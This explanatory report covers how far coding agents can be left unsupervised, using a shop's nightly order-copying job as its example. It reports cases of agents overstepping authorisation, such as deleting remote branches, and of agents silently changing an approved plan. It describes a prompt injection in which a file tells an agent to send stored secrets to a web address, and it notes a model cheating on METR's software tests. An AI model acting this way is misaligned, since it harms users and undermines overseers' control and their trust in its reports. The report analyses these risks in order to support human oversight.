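# Coding agents that plan, write, test and deploy software: what can be left unsupervised

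## What coding agents are and where people supervise them

A coding agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text, including code) that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read and edit files, run commands and act on the results. A user describes the software they want in ordinary language, and the agent plans the work, writes the code, tests it and, if it has the access, deploys it. Current examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, Windsurf, Amazon's Kiro and Google's Antigravity. They differ in interface and in the models they use, but their basic mechanism is much the same.

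Suppose a small shop sells through a website and keeps its books in a separate accounting database. Every morning somebody copies the previous day's orders into the database by hand. The owner asks a coding agent to build a nightly job that copies the new orders and emails her a summary.

This is a small request, perhaps a couple of hundred lines of code, but it requires access to read from the shop, write to the accounts and send mail in the shop's name. It is also ambiguous, because "new orders" could mean orders placed since midnight or orders that nobody has copied yet. After a failed run, those would be different sets of orders.

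The owner could have the agent write a script, which an ordinary scheduler then runs every night with no model involved. Or she could schedule the agent itself, and a model would work out each night how to move the orders. Google's tutorial for Antigravity shows a command for this. The script follows the same instructions every night, whether they are right or wrong, but the scheduled agent might do the job differently from one night to the next. In this example, she asks for the script.

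### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers put a harness around it, a program that supplies the model's tools, context, permissions and limits. The context is all the text that the model receives at one step. The loop then goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the context, which holds the owner's request, some standing instructions, a list of available tools and any files already loaded.
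2. The model replies with text. The reply may be a message to the owner, or it may contain a tool call, which is a short structured request to open a certain file, say, or to run a certain command.
3. The harness compares the call with its permission rules, and then runs it, refuses it or asks the owner.
4. The harness adds the output to the context, whether that is the contents of a file, the text of a web page or an error message.
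5. The model receives the longer context and replies again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on time, cost or steps.

For the nightly job, the first few calls would probably list the files behind the shop's website and open the ones that deal with orders. A later call writes the script and another runs it. The run fails because the accounting database has no column with the name the script used. The error message goes into the context, the model corrects the name, and the next run succeeds. With a chatbot, the owner would have had to run the script herself and paste the error back. But a successful run has real effects, so if the script was connected to the real accounts, the agent's test has written to them.

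Google's *Antigravity agent*, the documentation for a version that developers can call from their own programs, describes the same cycle of planning, acting and observing, repeated until the task is done. The agent can run commands in several programming languages, read and edit files, install packages, search the web and fetch pages. Unless somebody has added an outside check, the loop ends when the model stops calling tools, even if it has stopped by mistake before the task is finished.

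Long tasks are also limited by how much context a model can take in. Google's agent automatically compacts its context at around 135,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Compaction generally means replacing earlier material with a shorter version. An instruction from the start of a long session may therefore remain only as a paraphrase, which matters for instructions such as "don't touch the live database".

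### From the repository to the live system

Coding agents work within the routine programmers already had for putting new code into use. Most of the points where a person can stop a bad change are part of this routine, so its terms are useful to know.

A *repository* is the folder that holds a project's code and its history. *Version control* is the software, usually Git, that records each change so people can compare versions or go back to an old one. A *branch* is a separate line of changes inside a repository, where a programmer can work without affecting the main code. A *pull request* is a set of changes that its author submits for review before anyone merges them into the main code. An *automated build-and-test pipeline* is a program that assembles the software and runs its tests whenever somebody proposes or merges a change, and many pipelines also deploy the software. *Staging* is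 a copy of the live system for trying out changes. *Production* is the live system, with the data that real users depend on.

In the shop's case, the agent would write the script on a branch, run it against a staging copy of the accounting database, and open a pull request. Once somebody merged it, the pipeline would install the script in production, where it would first run that night.

Version control makes mistakes in code easy to undo, because anybody can restore the old version. It helps much less with what the code has already done. If a script adds 300 duplicate entries to the accounts, restoring yesterday's version won't remove them, and any email the script has sent can't be unsent.

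### From code completion to agents in the cloud

The earlier kind of AI programming help was code completion. As the programmer typed, a model proposed the rest of the line or function, and the programmer accepted it or kept typing. Supervision took almost no extra effort, because a suggestion entered the file only when the programmer accepted it. Chat assistants in a sidebar loosened this supervision slightly by proposing larger pieces of code.

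An agent-first environment is a development tool built around assigning tasks to agents and checking their work, with hand editing secondary. One example is Google's Antigravity, which has changed quickly since its launch in November 2025. It launched with two interfaces (Google, 2025). The Editor View kept completion and inline commands for programmers who wanted to work directly with the code. The Manager Surface let one person start several agents and watch them work in different projects at once. In Google's showcase task, an agent writes a feature, starts the application from the terminal and tests the feature in a browser, "all without synchronous human intervention". Google argued that reading through raw tool calls is tedious, so to help people trust the work, agents produce artifacts for them to check, such as task lists, screenshots and browser recordings.

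Part of Antigravity's technology came from Windsurf, a rival start-up. According to Dr. Web's *Was ist Google Antigravity?*, Google paid about $2.4 billion in July 2025 to license Windsurf's code non-exclusively and hire several of its people, including its chief executive, Varun Mohan. *How agents are reshaping software engineering* (Schneider, 2026) introduces Mohan as the lead of Antigravity.

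Google presented version 2.0 of Antigravity at its developer conference in May 2026, along with a way to run agents in the cloud (Osmani and Blount, 2026, *What Google I/O '26 means for developing agents on Google Cloud*). The screen for managing agents became a desktop application that works without a code editor, and the editor became a separate product. Techzine's *Google is fully committed to AI agents with the Antigravity platform* lists the other additions, including a command-line version, a kit for building custom agents, parallel sub-agents (agents that another agent starts to do part of a task), and scheduled tasks. Google's older command-line tool, Gemini CLI, stopped serving individual users on 18 June, and the Antigravity version replaced it (Real Python, *Google Antigravity*).

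From May, developers could start the Antigravity agent with a single call from their own software and have it work in an isolated, temporary Linux environment instead of on the user's own machine. *Introducing Managed Agents in the Gemini API* (Çevik and Schmid, 2026) describes this environment as a secure cloud sandbox. In August, ordinary users of the application got a more limited feature called Remote Control. Diario TI's *Google Antigravity permite controlar agentes de programación desde el navegador* reports that it let them steer an agent from a browser on another device, while the agent kept working on the original computer, which had to stay awake.

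In November 2026 Google added remote agents, which run in the cloud, to Antigravity. According to the dates in Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the rollout began on 3 November and had finished by 9 November. TecnoAndroid's *Google Antigravity 2.29* reports that the agents are open to subscribers on paid consumer plans and keep working after the user closes the laptop. It also relays the Antigravity team's description of how people would start a task, go for a coffee, grant any permissions from a phone, and come back to passed tests and a clean pull request. That description is a sales pitch, and it gives no figure for how often the pull request is actually clean.

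Over about a year, then, Google removed one occasion after another when a person would have been looking at the code anyway. People used to supervise an agent simply because they were at the keyboard, and now someone has to decide to do it. Although fewer people are watching, the move to the cloud probably left less within the agent's reach to damage, at least until the user connects something valuable. Under Remote Control, the agent works on a computer that also holds the user's files and credentials (passwords, keys and the like), whereas a remote agent works in an isolated machine, on a project built from a code repository or a Google Drive folder that the user has picked.

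### Three points at which a person can check

A person can check an agent's work before it starts, while it is happening or after it finishes. Current tools have settings for each.

Before the agent starts work, a person can check its plan. A command in Antigravity makes the agent write an implementation plan and wait for the user's approval, unless the user has set the review policy to "Always Proceed". During the work, the person can check individual actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Claude Code's default, which is to require the user's permission before the agent runs a command or modifies a file. Antigravity's security settings for each project can also require permission for commands and file access. After the work, the person can check the result using a walkthrough, screenshots and a diff (a comparison of the old and new code), or by reviewing a pull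 request.

Work is *unsupervised* when no person checks the plan, the individual actions or the result before it takes effect. The owner who reads the pull request for the nightly job before merging it has checked the code in time. But if the agent emailed a test summary to every customer while it was working, her review comes too late to stop those emails. Only a check on the plan or on the action itself could have done that.

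This definition of "unsupervised" is strict, so a job counts as supervised even if people check very little of it. For example, an owner who approves a one-page plan and goes to bed has supervised the job, even if nobody looks at the commands or the code. It is therefore more informative to ask separately whether anyone has to approve the plan, watch the commands, read the code or be present when it goes live. The answers can differ because the stages fail in different ways and some failures are much easier to undo than others.

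### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, an honest mistake, prompt injection and a misaligned model. The list covers what an agent does while it works, not ordinary bugs in the code it hands over, such as a nightly script that skips every order placed in the minute around midnight. These bugs can do as much harm, but no permission rule will catch them, because the agent did nothing it wasn't allowed to do.

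An overeager action is meant to serve the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. In a case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic says such behaviour is hard to catch because the agent's reasoning isn't hostile and the action looks like sensible problem-solving.

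In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how far the effects of an action will reach. In Anthropic's example, an agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. At the shop, an agent might empty the accounting database before a trial run because it wrongly believes it is connected to staging.

Overeagerness and mistakes overlap more than the list suggests. Anthropic classifies a deletion of remote branches as overeagerness but also attributes it to a misinterpreted instruction. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Clear names and separate passwords for staging and production would prevent many mistakes, but they would do little to stop an agent that has correctly identified what it is deleting and assumes the user would approve.

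In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, to divert it from its user's task. In Anthropic's example, a file contains an instruction to send the project's stored secrets to a web address "for validation". The agent loop makes this possible because the owner's request and the file's contents reach the model as text in the same context, and the model has to distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads. The nightly job is also exposed, since customers can type anything into a delivery note, and an agent that looks at sample orders will read it. Approving the plan offers limited protection, because the agent may not read the planted text until after the owner has approved it.

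A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic evaluates every model it releases for misalignment and says it doesn't "currently see this in practice". This is the company's account of its own models from when it was using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review agents' actions, so it doesn't show whether later models or other companies' models are misaligned. The evidence for overeagerness and honest mistakes is firmer. Anthropic has specific examples of both from internal testing and has tuned its safeguards to them. If a model were misaligned, its implementation plan and walkthrough would be the least reliable things to check, because the model would have written both. The commands it ran and the code it changed would be better evidence.

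## Planning the work and getting the plan approved

Mistakes are easiest to fix in the implementation plan, which an agent writes before coding to state what it intends to change and how. For example, if the agent has misunderstood which of a shop's orders a nightly job should copy into the accounts, the owner can correct the plan with one sentence. After the job has run for a month, somebody has to repair a month of accounts.

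### From a request to an approved plan

The details differ between products, but planning generally goes like this:

1. The agent explores the project. It opens files, searches the code and may run commands, but it doesn't change the source.
2. If the request leaves something open, the agent may ask the user about it.
3. The agent writes the plan. Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* describes this as an overview of what the agent intends to do, the technologies it will use and the changes it proposes.
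4. The user reads the plan and comments on it, and the agent revises it. This can go round several times.
5. The user approves the plan and the agent starts work.

Most agents also write a task list, which breaks the plan into concrete steps. In Google's tutorial, the agent writes this list after updating the plan and uses it to show progress. The list usually matters less to a reviewer than the plan, because by then the agent has settled the approach.

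The agent's questions are the weak point, because the user can judge only the ones it asks and won't see any it should have asked but didn't. The plan is the next chance to notice a missing question, provided the agent writes one and waits for somebody to read it.

### When the agent has to wait

Google's introductory tutorial uses the command `/plan` to request a plan, but the command isn't always necessary. In another Google tutorial, the agent writes a plan without it when asked for a conference website. That request has eleven numbered points, including details such as a 60-minute lunch break, and the tutorial accepts the plan unchanged. Accepting it unchanged does no harm on a website filled with dummy data. For the accounts, it would be safer to use the command and read the plan.

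The review policy determines whether the agent then stops. *agent modes settings*, an unofficial and possibly outdated copy of Google's documentation, lists two policies besides "Always Proceed". Under "Request Review", the agent always stops so that the user can read the plan and comment. Under "Agent Decides", the agent chooses whether to stop. This seems poorly suited to catching hidden assumptions, since an agent that hasn't noticed an assumption has no reason to request a review of it.

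Users comment on a plan by attaching notes to it, as they would on a shared document. When Google launched Antigravity, it promoted the agents' ability to take in comments on artifacts without stopping work. This is convenient when the comment is about the colour of a button, but if it is about which orders to copy, the agent may already have written code based on the old understanding, and perhaps run it.

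Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's separate plan mode. The user must choose it, either for one request or as a project's default. Otherwise, sessions on Pro, Max and Team subscriptions start in auto mode, where a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of a person. In plan mode, the agent can read files and run commands to explore, but the harness blocks edits to the source code until the user approves a plan. If the user has made it possible to bypass permissions in a session, the agent still has instructions not to edit, but the harness no longer enforces them.

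When the plan is ready, the user can approve it and continue in auto mode, approve it and review each edit by hand, or send it back with "No, keep planning". The user can also open the plan in a text editor and correct it.

An owner who picks the first of these options approves the plan and, with the same keypress, stops approving routine actions. Anthropic also notes that auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although the agent will still ask them if the user's prompt explicitly relies on them. So the agent is less likely to ask later about an assumption the owner missed in the plan. Another setting lets the user clear the planning conversation on approval. The agent then starts work without anything the owner explained there, unless it is also in the plan.

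Amazon's Kiro divides planning into three documents. Kiro's *Specs* describes the sequence:

- The requirements say what the software must do, as short user stories with conditions for accepting the result.
- The design covers the architecture, the flow of data, the handling of errors and the testing strategy.
- The tasks are the individual pieces of work, which the user can run one at a time or all together.

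In the standard workflow, the user approves each document before Kiro starts the next. Kiro writes requirements in EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), a notation with fixed sentence patterns. A requirement for the nightly job might read: "WHEN the nightly job starts, THE job SHALL copy every order it has not copied before." The owner can check that sentence without understanding the design, which would be harder if the plan mixed business rules with database tables.

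Kiro also offers a faster version called Quick Spec, which produces all three documents without stopping for approval. According to Kiro, clarifying questions at the start replace the approvals, and the user can still edit the documents afterwards. Kiro recommends Quick Spec for well-understood features, and unfortunately the nightly job looks like one.

### A plan with something missing

Suppose the agent has explored the shop's code and presents this plan:

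> Goal: copy new shop orders into the accounts every night and email a summary.
>
> 1. Keep a record of the last order number copied.
> 2. At 1 a.m., read every order with a higher number from the shop's database.
> 3. Add one entry to the accounts for each order, with its number, date, customer and total.
> 4. Email the owner the number of orders copied and their total value.
> 5. After a failed run, continue from the last number copied, so that the job neither skips nor repeats an order.
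> 6. Test on the staging copy with 20 sample orders, then run the job again and confirm that it adds nothing.

This is a decent plan. It defines "new orders" and handles a failed run. It also relies on the unstated assumption that an order never changes after the job has copied it.

Say a customer places a $240 order on Monday and phones on Tuesday to remove an item, reducing the total to $190. The shop's software changes the total but keeps the order number. The job never checks that number again, so the accounts still show $240. If this happens twice a day, about 60 entries will be wrong after a month. The test in step 6 won't reveal the error, because the sample orders don't change. The nightly email won't either, because its figures were correct when the job sent it.

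To notice the problem, a reviewer would have to know that people can change orders after placing them, that the shop's software overwrites the old total instead of creating a new order, and that the accounts should show the final amount. The owner certainly knows that orders can change and probably knows what the accounts should show. A programmer who has worked on the shop's database would know about the overwriting. The best reviewer might be whoever has been copying the orders by hand, since that person has presumably had to go back and correct some. The plan contains none of this information, so reading it more carefully wouldn't help much.

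The fix takes one more line, but somebody has to decide what the job should do when an order changes. It could overwrite the old entry, add a correcting entry, or list the changed orders in the email for a person to handle. Overwriting might alter figures that the owner has already reported for tax, so this is an accounting decision that the agent shouldn't make silently.

The owner could also ask for a list of assumptions at the end of every plan. If the list included "Orders do not change once copied", she would probably object at once. But this only helps with assumptions that the model can identify as such.

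### Searching the requirements for gaps

Kiro has an optional check for problems like this. According to Kiro's *Analyze Requirements*, the check takes minutes and examines the requirements together for contradictions, ambiguous wording, unstated assumptions and missing edge cases. It presents any it finds to the user as questions with suggested fixes.

Kiro's *Requirements analysis* explains the method. First, a language model rewrites vague requirements into testable ones, working backwards from the result the user wants and looking for anything that could prevent it. Next, a model translates each requirement into formal logic several times, and a solver (a program that can prove whether logical statements are compatible) groups the translations that would behave identically. If most translations agree, Kiro uses the majority version. If a few readings dominate, Kiro asks the user which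 one is right, as it probably would with the two readings of "new orders". If the translations differ widely, Kiro discards them, and the requirement needs rewording. Finally, the solver looks for rules that conflict and for situations that no rule covers.

This might find the edited order. In Kiro's own example, five requirements for deleting a property record didn't mention leases, and the rewriting step added a rule for properties with active leases. A rule for orders that change after copying would be a similar addition.

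Kiro names unwritten knowledge of the field as the part that most needs improvement. This knowledge consists of facts so familiar to the people involved that they don't write them down. The tool tries to supply these facts by sampling repeatedly from a language model and keeping the ones that recur. A model could well produce the general fact that customers change orders, but it has no obvious way to produce what a particular shop's bookkeeper does when that happens, unless that is written somewhere the model can read.

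It is also uncertain how well language models translate requirements into logic. Norheim and colleagues (2024), whom Kiro cites, found only weak evidence that they do this well, while Kiro reports good results from its own evaluation on individual requirements. The user can also let a language model answer the questions. This saves time, but the check then no longer involves the only person who knows what the shop wanted.

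### What the 39% rejection rate measures

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans they receive for approval, but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely.

It seems plausible that people review plans more carefully than permission prompts. A plan comes before the work and describes what the user wanted, whereas permission prompts can interrupt other work dozens or hundreds of times a day. Many of the people reading plans have also chosen plan mode, presumably because they wanted to review one. If a person can give an agent only limited attention, reviewing the plan seems a better use of it than reviewing the fortieth command.

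The two percentages don't reliably show how much attention reviewers pay, though. Most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so even a careful reviewer would approve most of them. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands needed changing, equally careful review of both would produce these figures.

Anthropic also doesn't say what it counted as a rejection. In Claude Code's menu, users request a change by choosing "No, keep planning", so the 39% probably includes people who liked the plan and wanted one small addition. Correcting the plan in a text editor and then approving it would probably count as an approval.

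Even a precisely defined rejection rate wouldn't show whether reviewers catch the faults that matter. If ten of 100 plans contain a serious hidden assumption, and reviewers reject 39 of the 100 for unrelated reasons, such as the choice of library or the number of files, about four of the ten will be rejected by chance and the other six will go ahead. Those four may still contain the assumption after revision, because the reviewers asked the agent to change something else.

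A better test would be to plant known faults in plans and count how often reviewers object to those specific faults. Anthropic ran a similar experiment on permission prompts by swapping in a dangerous command, but its article describes no equivalent for plans. Reviewers are probably better at spotting a written error, such as the wrong database name, than an omission. If so, the edited order is close to the worst case.

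### Unclear requests and departures from the plan

The evidence that unclear requests do damage is stronger than the evidence that plan review repairs it. Kiro cites two studies from 2025. Larbi and colleagues took clear programming prompts and made them ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. The share of first attempts that passed the tests dropped by 20–40%, and 60–90% of the syntactically valid code did the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues found that models silently fill in missing requirements. These incomplete prompts were about twice as likely to give worse results when the model or wording changed, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%.

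Kiro sells a remedy for unclear requirements, so it has an interest in making the problem look large, and it doesn't specify in its summary whether the falls are in per cent or percentage points. Still, the nightly-orders plan is an example of an agent silently filling a gap in the requirements. The result about changing models also gives the owner a reason to write down the missing rule even if the current agent guesses it correctly, because another model may guess differently after an update.

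As Kiro describes them, neither study measured how often an agent would ask questions if allowed to, or how much a human review of the plan would have recovered. Google's tutorials, Kiro's *Specs* and Anthropic's article on auto mode don't give figures for these either, or for how often finished work departs from an approved plan.

An agent can depart from a plan after it has been approved. In Claude Code, approval ends plan mode and switches the session to another permission mode, which controls the kinds of action the agent can take, such as editing files. The plan itself is text that the model is supposed to follow. Suppose the agent starts on the nightly job and discovers that the shop doesn't issue order numbers in sequence. It has to depart from the plan, since "every order with a higher number" would miss some orders. If it switches to the order's date without telling anyone, a failed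 run could again leave a gap in the accounts, which step 5 was meant to prevent. Kiro marks tasks as completed while the agent works, but a completed task can contain a decision nobody approved. To find it, the owner or a programmer would have to compare the code with the plan.

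## Writing code: how large a task agents complete, and how reliably

Once the owner has approved the plan, the agent writes the code, and its chance of getting the code right depends a good deal on the size of the job. The best-known measurements of this come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

METR reports a time horizon for each model it tests. This is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR would expect a model with a 50% horizon of two hours to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent usually works several times faster than the person.

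### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable timings, METR uses estimates.
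2. An agent attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's successes and failures. The curve gives the probability of success for each task length, on a logarithmic scale, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

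The curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the probability of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So if an agent has failed at a task twice, running it again may well waste money.

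The people METR times also start with little or no knowledge of the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. The programmer who built the shop's database might write the nightly job in an hour, while a freelancer might need an afternoon. A time horizon should be compared with the freelancer's time.

### The latest horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the best models' 50% horizon at around 110 minutes. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left too few failures to show where its success rate drops to half.

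Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, did better still. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives Mythos Preview's 50% horizon as at least 16 hours, and notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long. METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The model's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes is probably more dependable, because it relies less on a handful of very long tasks.

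In June, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, but the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR didn't consider any of these values reliable.

On 20 November, METR published an update with harder tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which assesses public models on work relevant to AI research. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

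### From 50% to 99%

A 50% horizon isn't much use for work that nobody will check. Even at an 80% success rate, an owner who hands over 100 tasks should expect about 20 failures. She would presumably want about 99%, and even then an agent that did a job every night would fail three or four times a year.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But two points determine a logistic curve, so Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% horizons are enough to calculate where its 99% horizon would be if the curve held.

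The calculation is easiest with odds, which are 1 to 1 at a 50% success rate and 4 to 1 at 80%. Task length falls from 16 hours at 50% to 3.1 hours at 80%, so on this curve the odds quadruple each time the task gets about 5.2 times shorter. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, which takes about 3.3 of these steps. The task then has to be about 230 times shorter than 16 hours, or roughly four minutes long.

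| Success rate | Odds of success | Length of task on this curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 3.1 hours |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1.2 hours |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 29 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4 minutes |

The last three rows are extrapolations, and the four-minute figure for the 99% horizon is especially uncertain, partly because the 16-hour figure for the 50% horizon is only a lower bound. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed at 3.1 hours, the curve would be less steep and the 99% horizon would fall below one minute.

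The curve may also have the wrong shape for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute tasks are hardly easier for an AI than 30-minute ones. On the simple curve above, success rises from 95% on 30-minute tasks to over 99% on 2-minute tasks. If Fithian is right, a model that the curve rates as 95% reliable on half-hour tasks might be little better on four-minute ones, or it might be close to 99% reliable on both.

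The human timings add more uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that if the timings had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That alone would put the 99% point anywhere from about two to ten minutes.

The four-minute figure isn't reliable enough to plan around. It is much more believable that the gap between the time horizons at 50% and 99% reliability is very large, and that a model that completes half of its two-day jobs can still fail at some half-hour ones. The figures will also go out of date quickly. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to the ones it publishes. If they double every four months, as the 50% horizon recently did, four minutes would become about an hour in 16 months.

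### What coding benchmarks can still show

Companies have often advertised their models' coding ability with a score on SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 problems, each taken from a real issue (a bug report or request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent changes the project's code, and tests check whether the change works.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and argued that the benchmark no longer measures progress at the frontier. Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, summarises OpenAI's two complaints as contamination and test design. The first is that models have seen some of the problems in training, so they may be remembering a fix instead of working it out. The second is that some tests reject correct solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI examined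 138 problems that models often failed and found such tests in at least 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

This makes high scores hard to interpret. If one model gets 80% and another gets 88%, the second may be better at fixing bugs, or it may have memorised more of what these tests require. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A large gap is still some evidence that the higher-scoring model is better at fixing bugs, particularly if the same organisation tested both.

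Who ran the test matters because a score depends on both the model and its harness, and a developer can choose a harness and settings that suit its own model. Epoch AI runs models itself, on the 484 problems that work on its systems, which makes its scores easier to compare with each other. But it upgraded its harness significantly in February 2026, so earlier scores aren't strictly comparable with later ones.

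Outside evaluators aren't always fully independent. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

### Patches that pass the tests but wouldn't be merged

Passing even a sound test doesn't show that a project would want the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Of the pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and the other 31 were included to check whether the tests were rejecting good code.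 The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each pull request.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR scored models relative to that rate, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than on the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

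The maintainers gave three main kinds of reason for rejecting a patch:

- **Code quality.** The code was too long-winded, for example, or ignored the project's standards.
- **Damage elsewhere.** The patch fixed the issue but broke other code.
- **Core functionality.** The patch didn't properly fix the problem, even though it had passed the tests.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. More of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed review than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but maintainers also found more that passed the tests without fixing the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many of the rejections shifted to code quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models on code quality.

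How much this matters to the shop depends on the reason. The owner could accept an ugly script that copies the orders correctly, at least until somebody has to change it. A script that passes its tests but copies the wrong orders is a much bigger problem, and she is less likely than an experienced maintainer to notice it.

METR doesn't claim that the study reveals a fundamental limit. The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. Newer models may also do better. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The problems were also small. In METR's sample from the benchmark, the human fix changed about 17 lines on average, while the nightly job might need a couple of hundred.

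The 31 failed patches provide a rough check on OpenAI's audit. They covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected an acceptable patch on only one. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's 59.4%, because a test that could reject a correct solution doesn't affect the result when the agent's solution is wrong anyway. The sample is also very small.

### How agents do on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents finish the company's researchers' tasks without help. The success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October figures suggest a 50% horizon of around two hours on this work. Mythos Preview's curve would give about 80% for a three-hour task, even though OpenAI's agents had several more months of progress behind them by October.

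In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes this gap as evidence that extrapolating METR's chart greatly overestimates what agents can do in practice. He also cites data from Google and argues that the gap is growing. He attributes the gap to test designers favouring tasks a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

METR's own descriptions of its tasks support much of this. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR has acknowledged: a program scores every task, none of the tasks involves dealing with other agents, and very few penalize a single mistake. At the shop, one such mistake, like writing test data to the real accounts, could be the most expensive part of the job.

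Still, OpenAI's figures and METR's measure slightly different things. OpenAI estimates success on its own work, and its researchers may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. METR's tasks stay the same across models within a version of its suite. OpenAI's figures are probably the better guide to how an agent will do in a real company, although few companies do work like OpenAI's.

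The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. These are OpenAI's success rates, some of them from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*:

| Kind of work | Success without human help | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | OpenAI |
| Communication | 69% | TechRadar |
| Analysis | 58% | TechRadar |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | TechRadar |
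| Launching training runs | 35% | OpenAI |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% | OpenAI |

The tasks in these rows may differ in length, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of work. Still, agents do surprisingly badly at writing software, given how much of the progress in AI has been in coding. This may be because code for serving models has to fit into a large existing system, while an agent monitoring a training run mostly has to notice when something goes wrong. TechRadar also reports that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

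### Small, well-specified and easily checked tasks

Small tasks are the safest to hand over. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a cost experiment that gives some evidence for this, besides the time horizons. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Volunteers had already spent nearly two years on the same task. METR estimated that human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Agents were better value than people only on small budgets, up to $3,300 at best. These estimates are very uncertain, and the task was unusually hard because the easy improvements had already been made.

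Clear instructions help too. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and the studies of ambiguous prompts that Kiro cites support the same conclusion. In the nightly job, "add one entry for each order, with its number, date, customer and total" is clear, but "handle changed orders sensibly" doesn't specify a policy, so the agent could write flawless code that implements the wrong one.

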